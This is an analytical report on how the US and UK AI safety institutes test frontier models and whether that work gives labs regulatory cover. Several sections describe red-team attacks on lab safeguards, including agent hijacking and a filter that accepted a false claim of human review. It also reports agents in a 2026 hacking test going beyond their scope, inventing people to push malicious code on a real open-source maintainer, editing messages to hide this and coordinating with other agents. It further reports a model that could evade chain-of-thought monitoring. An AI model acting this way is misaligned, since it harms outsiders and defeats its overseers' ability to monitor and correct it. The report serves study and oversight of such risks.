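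NIST says the agreements are meant to help the two sides share information, to encourage labs to improve their products, and to give the government a clear view of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition". The last purpose fits the institute's orders to compare American models with Chinese ones. A lab that hands over a model may therefore be helping officials compare countries' progress as well as find dangers.

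Under an agreement, the lab gives testers access to a model before and after its release. Labs often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about how well a model can write malware if it refuses to write any. Testers need different help to attack the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policies on biological misuse. The company also let testers switch off individual defences and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users.

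The American tests cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and other threats to national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations.

The testers report flaws to the lab, which needs the details to fix them. Other officials see results too. The American institute convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who regularly give feedback. The British institute, the AI Security Institute, says it briefs policymakers at home and in allied governments. The public learns only what an institute publishes or a lab chooses to disclose, and the American institute has published little since June 2026.

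If a test goes badly, the lab decides what to do about it. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. The timing of access therefore matters. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that a later review could still uncover problems, but too late for the lab to change its safeguards before launch.

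### From test to repair

ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites on a user's behalf. The American institute's testers had early access, which helped them learn how OpenAI had built it, and they attacked the finished product after its release in July 2025. They found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. At first they thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a technique the institute also used on DeepSeek's models, the attack worked about half the time.

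A skilled attacker could have used this method to take over the computer the agent was working on and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. The testers told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The repair was valuable, but customers were apparently already using the product when the testers found the flaws.

The British institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 its testers attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would try again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

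The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its products, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained the filters that detect dangerous requests. By the end, the British testers judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. They could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had exempted the testers from its usual bans, but an ordinary attacker who set off so many warnings would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

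Both institutes also tested Anthropic's filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of attack that got past them. For example, the filters let a request through if it contained a false statement that a person had reviewed it, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that the company redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack. The redesign is the most substantial change that either lab described, because it may have stopped attacks that nobody had tried yet.

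All three accounts come from the labs, which published them on the same day in September 2025 and had an interest in looking cooperative. The institutes endorsed them. NIST wrote that the labs had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of its institute's work, and AISI directed its readers to both posts. But Anthropic didn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how many it repaired, and OpenAI gave the number of reports it received without saying how many flaws it left unfixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the problems the labs fixed, or whether they left the ones that were expensive to fix.

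Later evidence suggests safeguards have continued to improve. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the time British testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The labs were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so the institute deserves only part of the credit. Its testers were still finding vulnerabilities in 2026.

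### Would somebody else have found the same flaws?

Oversight by an institute is worth less if the labs or private testers would soon have found the same problems. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the vulnerabilities government researchers found were "previously undiscovered". OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work on its biological safeguards, across three campaigns, as well as tests by other outside groups. So the British testers found flaws in a system that others were also examining closely, although OpenAI didn't say how much of that other testing came first.

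The testers' access probably explains much of their success. OpenAI wrote that some of the failures they found would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover without such access. A private company with the same prototypes and permissions might have found many of them too. Finding the ChatGPT Agent flaws, for instance, required expertise in ordinary computer security and in AI agents, which good private testers also have. Nothing OpenAI has published about that case suggests that the testers needed secret intelligence.

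Governments have the most reason to keep quiet about tests that require secret information, such as those on weapons, so the published fixes may understate what the institutes add. Outsiders can't check this. The public record supports only the conclusion that the institutes found real flaws sooner than others would have, though other skilled testers could probably have found many of them.

METR, the best-known private alternative, grew out of ARC Evals, one of the British taskforce's first partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR and the two institutes among the organisations that have tested the company's models. METR concentrates on what AI systems can do by themselves, so it might well have missed a weakness in a filter for biological requests. But it can examine questions about loss of control that are no longer prominent in the American institute's instructions.

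In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that in one year the company had made progress that would have taken about two years at its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. He also describes METR as having close ties to the industry.

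A government institute doesn't need commissions from labs, so its staff are freer to disappoint them, but it does need access to their models. British testers lost access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 at launch, so public money had not ended their dependence on the labs. Institute staff also work inside governments and can take a worrying result directly to a minister, which private testers can't easily do.

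### Has a test ever stopped a release?

Neither lab's 2025 account mentions cancelling or delaying a release because of an institute's findings. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately not tied the British work on biological safeguards to any single launch. The benefit is that testers can keep finding flaws as a system changes, but there may be no point at which a bad result could block a release.

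The absence of a public example is weak evidence, because a lab could postpone a model without explaining why. NIST says the American institute has evaluated some advanced models that remain unreleased. Developers may have held these models back because of the tests, but the models may also have been early versions that nobody planned to sell. The government pulled Anthropic's two best models from the market in June 2026, but the American institute seems to have had little role in that decision.

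Supporters worried about loss of control have more reason to care about the power to stop a release than those worried about misuse. The 2025 repairs were to filters, product settings and computer security, which a lab can change without delaying a launch. If testers found that a model was deceiving its operators, a better filter might not help, and the safe response could be to withhold the model and stop using it internally. That would be a far greater sacrifice for a lab than anything OpenAI or Anthropic described in 2025, so those repairs are poor evidence of how either company would respond.

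### How quickly are models learning to hack?

Some tests are meant to inform governments about a trend rather than find a flaw for a lab to fix. The British institute's best-known result of this kind concerns hacking. Its researchers estimate how long an expert would need for each of a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in software. They then work out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes.

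In November 2025 the researchers estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and UK AISI gave the same rate the following month in its first public report on trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports that by February 2026 the researchers had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the earlier rate, the tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year. At the revised rate, they would become almost six times as long.

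The researchers explain the method's weaknesses at length. They timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. The tasks are also narrower than a real attack on a defended network. However, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, so the result doesn't depend on any single model.

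To keep results comparable over time, the researchers limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Even so, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and without the limit the newest models' success rates were too high to calculate a meaningful task length.

The researchers therefore also used two simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a long attack after gaining entry. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview also completed the other simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. These networks had no active defenders, so a real company with a competent security team might be harder to attack.

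Private researchers have measured the same trend. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, put the doubling time at about five months, although he relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take to do the tasks. The company Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and arrived at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The British researchers calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR's tests, which cover software engineering more broadly.

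| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, November 2025 | Hacking tasks | 8 months |
| British institute, February 2026 | Hacking tasks, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters, 2025 | Hacking tasks | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's results, as analysed by the British institute | Software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

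The agreement between these figures makes the British finding more credible but weakens the case that only a government could have produced it. Peters had a similar figure while the institute was still estimating eight months. METR had tested Mythos Preview too, so the institute was not the only outsider with access. A minister might still rely more easily on a number from the government's own staff than on one from a researcher's personal website.

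### The British institute's own incident

An institute can itself endanger outsiders, as the British hacking test of July 2026 showed when agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's researchers were comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. They had switched off the labs' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the 122 runs, agents used that access to go beyond the test. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

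In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code.

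The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed it on the 28th and contained it within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked until then. The institute admitted it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its researchers had also not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules.

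Specialists disagreed about how badly the institute had behaved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice". But Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the incident shared a lack of monitoring with others that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that "you just don't test without monitoring". Martin's criticism is more persuasive, because the institute exists to anticipate what advanced models might do, yet in this test the safety of strangers depended partly on an alert volunteer.

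On the same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident involving a private tester. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of OpenAI's models, had accidentally connected a simulation to the internet. The simulation's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. The British incident therefore undermines any assumption that a public body will be safer than a private tester, though it doesn't show that a government tester is more careless.

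The institute also learned something from the incident, which it called the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The conditions were unusual, and its researchers were not sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, an agent that deceives people in pursuit of an ordinary goal is close to what many supporters fear. The institute published its findings a week after noticing the problem. It also planned to have METR review the incident, which was sensible because the institute should not be the only judge of its own mistake.

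OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after the institute discovered it, and in response announced a review of its arrangements with all outside testers. The review covers when testers may have internet access or models with weaker safeguards. Some tightening is justified, but a lab could also use stricter rules to keep testers from learning what a model can really do.

### From test results to the prime minister

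The institute's work reached Parliament in September, when Narayan (2026) cited the five-month doubling in a statement to MPs, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said the newest models were ahead of that trend. He also described the summer's incidents, including the institute's own, and warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI's abilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it.

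Narayan also said that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, and that ministers would use evidence from the institute when considering whether to strengthen the cyber-security rules for autonomous systems. One programme is on protecting against biological threats from AI and the other is on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The review of the rules is a fairly direct route from a test to a policy discussion. But the £115 million was part of a defence investment plan, and Narayan did not say that the institute's results had prompted the funding.

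The minister was also under pressure from others. Three days earlier, the chair of a Commons committee had asked in a letter, published on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments from labs were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The minister might have made a statement even if the institute had never tested a model. The institute contributed a measured trend and a detailed account of one incident, which made the statement more precise.

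On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn about labs using AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their view that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

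Their most troubling point was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might become available only once it was under way. If so, testing each model shortly before release would give poor warning, because the important changes would happen inside the labs between releases. Governments would also need to know how much of a lab's research was being done by AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, was more cautious in places, explaining that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

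The next day Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also read the letter's main conclusion aloud, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had asked the institute to publish the letter.

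This shows that Burnham used the letter, but not that it caused his announcement. A government could hardly have planned a new committee and a G20 agenda in one day. More likely, the letter set down advice he had already heard, or officials prepared it to accompany the speech. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his concern to conversations over several days with the institute and the leaders of AI labs. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date.

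Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In September he had acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons, as AJ Bell reported in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Several heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier models that month, and Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*.

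The institute probably influenced what Burnham said, and perhaps how firmly he said it. He read MPs a sentence written by its directors, who had no AI product to sell, and included their admission of uncertainty. Lab leaders could have told him much the same thing, but their warnings are easier to dismiss as marketing or as an attempt to shape regulation. The institute may also have had more influence through unrecorded conversations in the preceding days than through the letter.

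So far the labs have not had to change anything as a result. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so testing remained voluntary. He wants leaders to sign the compact in November 2027, although he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Any agreement would also need support from the United States, where most of the leading labs are based. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed in September the idea that AI needs any guardrail except a strong and smart president.

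## Has working closely with the labs given them cover?

Working closely with the labs has probably given them a little cover, but nobody has shown that a law failed because an institute existed. The closest case is from California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have set binding rules for frontier models and mentioned the American institute's work in his explanation. Labs have also cited government testing when critics challenged them, and OpenAI has offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws, though legislators mostly refused.

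A lab that boasts about government tests gains cover only if pressure for stronger checks also weakens. Proving that it did would require showing that a law, or pressure strong enough to change what a lab did, was on its way and would have arrived without the institute. The second part is harder to show, because labs lobby against laws whether or not anyone tests their models. Good evidence would be a legislator who switched sides and gave the testing as the reason, or a memo advising a minister that the institute made a bill unnecessary, but nothing like that has come to light.

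### How labs describe the tests

With each major model, labs publish a system card, a long technical report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Early cards included little about the institutes' work. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested the model for catastrophic risks, and it listed the subjects of the tests but not the results. Readers could easily assume that the two governments had found nothing serious.

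OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a much fuller account, including findings that were bad for OpenAI. During simulated hacking exercises, British testers saw Astra attack targets outside the exercise. It made some honest contributions to an open-source project to win the developers' trust, then wrote malicious code for the project and invented people to deceive them. Astra behaved like this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the testers ruled it out more clearly. No real project was at risk. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the testers could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

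The testers also asked whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They found that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra could do much more without writing out its reasoning and could control what it did write far better. They concluded that these abilities could help it evade monitoring. But they did not test whether it would succeed, and they did not have time to finish the tests in which Astra works as an agent.

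OpenAI also published its *Safety overview* (2026), a short list of "the most important things to know" about the launch, which far more people will have read than the card.

| What British testers found | What OpenAI wrote in the overview |
|---|---|
| Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking exercises | Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope; no mention of the attacks |
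| Astra followed instructions on how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, Sol in 48% | Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol; no figures |
| Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon on maths problems was 30.9 minutes, Sol's 3.6 | No mention |
| Astra never sabotaged AI safety research in their tests | No mention |

OpenAI admitted in the overview that Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's own monitors, but it did not mention that government testers had seen Astra attack outsiders in a simulation. The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left this out too. OpenAI had announced that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Those figures and the institute's probably come from different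 tests, so both can be right, but customers who saw only OpenAI's would have thought the problem was solved.

OpenAI did not borrow much credibility from the institute here. It could have put the institute's name in the overview, alongside the reassuring result about sabotage, but didn't. But its omissions show that a lab can bury a government's warning in a document that few people read. Socket could still criticise the announcement because OpenAI had printed the findings in the card.

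Labs can also get outside support from private testers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the danger from the model speeding up AI research to be low, and said METR's tests were consistent with this. It also described attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards by three private organisations. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access, so it evidently did not need the institute's name to launch. If both institutes closed, labs could still cite respectable outsiders, although a government's name probably reassures legislators more than a contractor's.

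Google gave a clearer example in 2025 of a lab using an institute's credibility to defend itself. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took weeks to publish a model card. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise to be open about its safety testing. Google told *Time* that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British institute. But the institute had apparently received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, so its testing did little to answer a complaint about what Google had done before then.

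The British institute limits this problem by publishing some results itself. For example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also cautioned that ordinary users might not have access to the same abilities. A high score is a warning to ministers. It may also help a lab sell the model to companies that want to find flaws in their own software, but that commercial benefit doesn't protect the lab from regulation.

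Labs have cited institute testing without giving the results, and Google used such testing to answer its critics. No one has shown that either practice cost a bill any votes. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google were asking it to keep a voluntary promise, and other MPs still called for legislation the year after Google replied.

### California's veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should handle such risks.

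On 29 August, the day after the bill passed the state Assembly, the American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Anyone following the debate would have understood this as an argument against the bill, though he did not name it.

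A month later, Newsom vetoed the bill, which had passed both houses. His veto message said that any Californian approach had to be based on evidence, and noted that the American institute was developing guidance on national security risks. No other public case comes as close to meeting the test for cover.

It still falls short because Newsom's main objection was to the bill's design. He thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He was also under pressure from technology companies, investors and prominent members of his own party, who would all have opposed the bill even without an institute. Newsom could also have cited other federal work. The institute probably gave him a supporting argument for a decision he would have made anyway.

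The damage was also partly temporary. In September 2025 Newsom signed a weaker law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which makes large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have introduced. Anthropic lists the act among the laws its risk-management framework is meant to satisfy, and it uses outside testers under that framework. If the institute contributed to the veto, Californians lost about a year of regulation and some of the stronger requirements.

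### Voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI made a more explicit offer in March 2025, in its response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and the labs. The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". In exchange, the government would protect labs from the 781 AI bills that Lehane counted in state legislatures that year.

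Under the proposal, companies that volunteered would share what they knew about risks and new abilities, and could test models on secure government premises. The government would give them classified information about threats, help them win federal contracts and protect any company information they shared. It would also shield them from liability, including under state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

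If Congress had accepted, this would have been a very clear case of cover. Labs could have escaped binding state rules by joining a scheme they were free to leave. The public would have depended entirely on how well federal testers did their work, and the testers would have had no power to act on their findings.

Lehane proposed, among other things, that the reformed institute compare American AI with that of adversaries, check foreign models for backdoors and help write technical standards. Lutnick gave the institute all three tasks in June. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wrote the institute's new instructions, because the administration already wanted to beat China at AI and the old institute already worked on standards. Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that OpenAI's lobbying caused the change, and nobody has produced any.

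In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so OpenAI did not get what it wanted most. The companies would also have wanted to override state laws without the institute. Just Security compared what labs, business groups and others told the White House, and found that overriding state AI laws was a main theme. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* found OpenAI's request unsurprising, because the White House had asked how to reduce burdens on companies.

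There are reasonable arguments for a single federal system, but they support a federal law that labs have to obey. A state government can't easily test whether a model would help to build a nuclear weapon, because it has neither the secret information nor the specialists. Fifty different sets of rules would also burden small companies more than OpenAI. Lehane, however, was asking the government to remove binding rules in return for cooperation on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

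OpenAI tried a narrower version that August in a letter to Newsom. It proposed that California treat a lab as complying with state rules if the lab had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the American institute. A voluntary agreement with the institute would then have given a lab legal protection without any action by Congress. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act the following month anyway.

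In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If its lawyers succeed, labs will get much of the relief that OpenAI asked for, whether or not the institute tests their models.

### Why do labs want a stronger American institute?

Labs have asked several times for a stronger institute, which looks suspicious because the institute examines them. An innocent explanation is that labs benefit from competent testing. Government specialists can tell them things about weapons that they can't legally learn elsewhere, and a serious accident at one lab would hurt the others. But the same lab may also prefer an examiner without powers to a regulator with them.

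A lab's other requests are a better guide to its motives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the October 2024 letter that asked Congress to put the institute into law. They did not ask for anything to be removed in return, so the letter is little evidence that they wanted cover. In March 2025 OpenAI did ask for something in return. Anthropic, also responding to the White House that month, urged it to keep the institute and its testing agreements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and the company endorsed the California act before Newsom signed it. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons, since rules that it already met might burden its rivals more. But a lab that also supports binding state law is not trying to use the institute to prevent it.

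A supporter who joins a lab in campaigning for the institute should therefore look at what else the proposal would do. The 2024 campaign added a check on the labs without removing any. Backing OpenAI's 2025 plan because it promised the institute a larger role would have helped weaken state oversight.

### Why has Britain not passed an AI law?

Britain's Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the labs' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislation on the safety of frontier AI.

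The timing and the reported reasons suggest that Britain's institute, though respected, is not why the country has no AI law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared driving AI companies away. In June it reported another delay, because ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover training AI on copyrighted work. Neither explanation depends on the institute. The narrow bill that ministers set aside would have required labs to give the institute their models to test, so the delay hurt the institute.

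The institute may still have made the delay easier to defend. A minister asked what the government is doing about dangerous AI can point to the institute and the flaws it has found. Without the institute, the minister would have had to admit that the government was doing very little, and might have felt more pressure to legislate. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that an MP gave up on a bill for this reason.

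The institute's record has also strengthened the case for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and then listed ten gaps around it, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's release and of any system for independently checking labs' safety claims. The MPs argued for legislation because the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Supporters had hoped in 2023 that testing would lead to regulation in this way. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes calls for regulation as growing louder that October.

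### Do testers soften their criticism to keep their access?

A lab can refuse to give testers its next model if it dislikes what they wrote about the last one. Testers who know this might tone down a finding, leave out the lab's name or share the worst details only in private. Outsiders would then think the labs are safer than they are.

The labs showed early on that they could withhold access to unreleased models. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading lab to have given the British institute any such access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a good idea but very hard to do. Practical problems probably explain part of the delay, because the institute was new and nobody had worked out how to share an unreleased model securely. Anthropic gave British testers Claude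 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had both tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The British institute was cautious in return. When it published its first detailed test results, in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colour. Readers could learn that some chatbots had weak safeguards, but not which companies made them. The institute had also been testing models for two years before it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It may have been protecting its access to models, or worried about helping attackers and drawing unfair comparisons while its methods were new. The public record doesn't show which.

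The institute's later behaviour suggests that depending on the labs has not made it timid. It now names models, as when it reported what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in the July 2026 hacking test. It was also blunt in the Astra card, which OpenAI itself published. The testers said that they had not had enough time and that OpenAI's system had often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated attacks. The institute had planned to use these summaries to monitor models during its own hacking tests, so this was a practical complaint against a company whose cooperation it needed.

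Testers could draw the opposite lesson from what happened with Anthropic soon afterwards. In August the institute published its report on the July test, and on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. eWeek noted that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations, and asked why Mythos 5.1 was different. The decision worried British officials, according to the Financial Times.

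There is no evidence that the lost access was retaliation by Anthropic. The White House's request that labs withhold new models from Britain is a likelier explanation. Anthropic had acknowledged that failures in both security controls and its model's behaviour contributed to the incident, and it had paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened security. But testers could become more cautious even if Anthropic never meant to punish anyone, because some may remember the order of events when they write their next report.

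The labs might also have a formal right to control what testers publish. NIST's public description of the American agreements doesn't mention a lab's right to approve or withhold findings, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described one in their 2025 accounts of the testing. Labs have a good reason to see a report before publication, because it might reveal a trade secret or an unfixed flaw. But a lab that is allowed to correct errors can end up negotiating the wording too. Outsiders can't tell how much influence the labs have over the reports without seeing the full agreements.

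Softened criticism would not by itself prove cover either. Someone would need to show that a public finding was milder than the private one, and that the harsher version would have led to a law or forced a lab to change. The refusals and delays of access did happen. Self-censorship by the testers is plausible, especially in 2024, but neither it nor any effect on legislation has been proven.

### Staff who move between institutes and labs

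Both institutes recruited heavily from labs, and some of their people have since gone to work for labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. Under her, the institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic and tested the company's models. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

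The prospect of such a move can tempt testers to go easy on the labs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. A tester who may want to triple their salary in two years has a reason not to make enemies at the companies most likely to hire them. Testers could also be lenient without intending to, because people who expect to work together later tend to give one another the benefit of the doubt.

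On the other hand, an institute that refused to hire from labs would struggle to test their models, and one that barred its staff from joining labs would lose many applicants. Staff who move to a lab may also take the institute's standards with them. Some leave for other places, as Geoffrey Irving did to start a non-profit. The British institute's harshest public report of 2026 was about a model from Anthropic. If staff were protecting future employers, one would expect them to go easy on Anthropic, because it is a popular employer among people worried about AI catastrophe.

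Nobody has publicly shown that a tester dropped or softened a finding while negotiating for a job at a lab. Kelly's move proves only that the institutes and the labs hire from the same small group of people. To establish that it helped give the labs cover, someone would have to show that her prospects at Anthropic affected the institute's work and that stricter work would have led to stronger checks.

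### Britain's agreements with the labs

The British government also wants to use the labs' products. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that it would explore using Anthropic's Claude to improve public services. Meyer reported that no financial terms were mentioned. The government signed similar agreements with OpenAI in July, covering possible uses in areas such as education, defence and justice, and with Google DeepMind in December, emphasising scientific research. In 2025 one department was responsible for attracting AI companies, finding uses for their products and testing them for dangers.

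This is a real conflict of interest. If testers found a serious flaw in Claude a week before ministers planned to launch a public service built on it, publishing the flaw would embarrass the ministers as well as Anthropic, so Anthropic would have allies inside the government. The conflict will get worse if public services come to depend on one company's model and can't easily switch.

The government has another economic interest in the institute's reputation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of testing AI systems and checking claims about them. Ministers who want to sell British testing abroad have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, since no one can test a frontier model without access to it. But foreign customers would want evidence that British testers are independent, so this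 interest does not always favour the labs.

A government that buys AI systems also has good reasons to learn about their flaws. The agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind included promises of closer cooperation with the institute, so they may have improved its access. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop the institute from later publishing unwelcome results about both companies' models.

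The test for cover also requires that the institute was the cause. Ministers courted the labs because they wanted investment, growth and cheaper public services, and they would have wanted them without the institute. The agreements may well have made ministers less willing to regulate. If so, the harm came from the government's economic policy, and closing the institute would not have prevented it.

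### Scale AI's benchmark

The American institute has also worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI models and sells them to governments and businesses. Scale announced a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, and the two released their first joint product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions concern knowledge that can be used for good or bad purposes. For example, a method for synthesising a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one.

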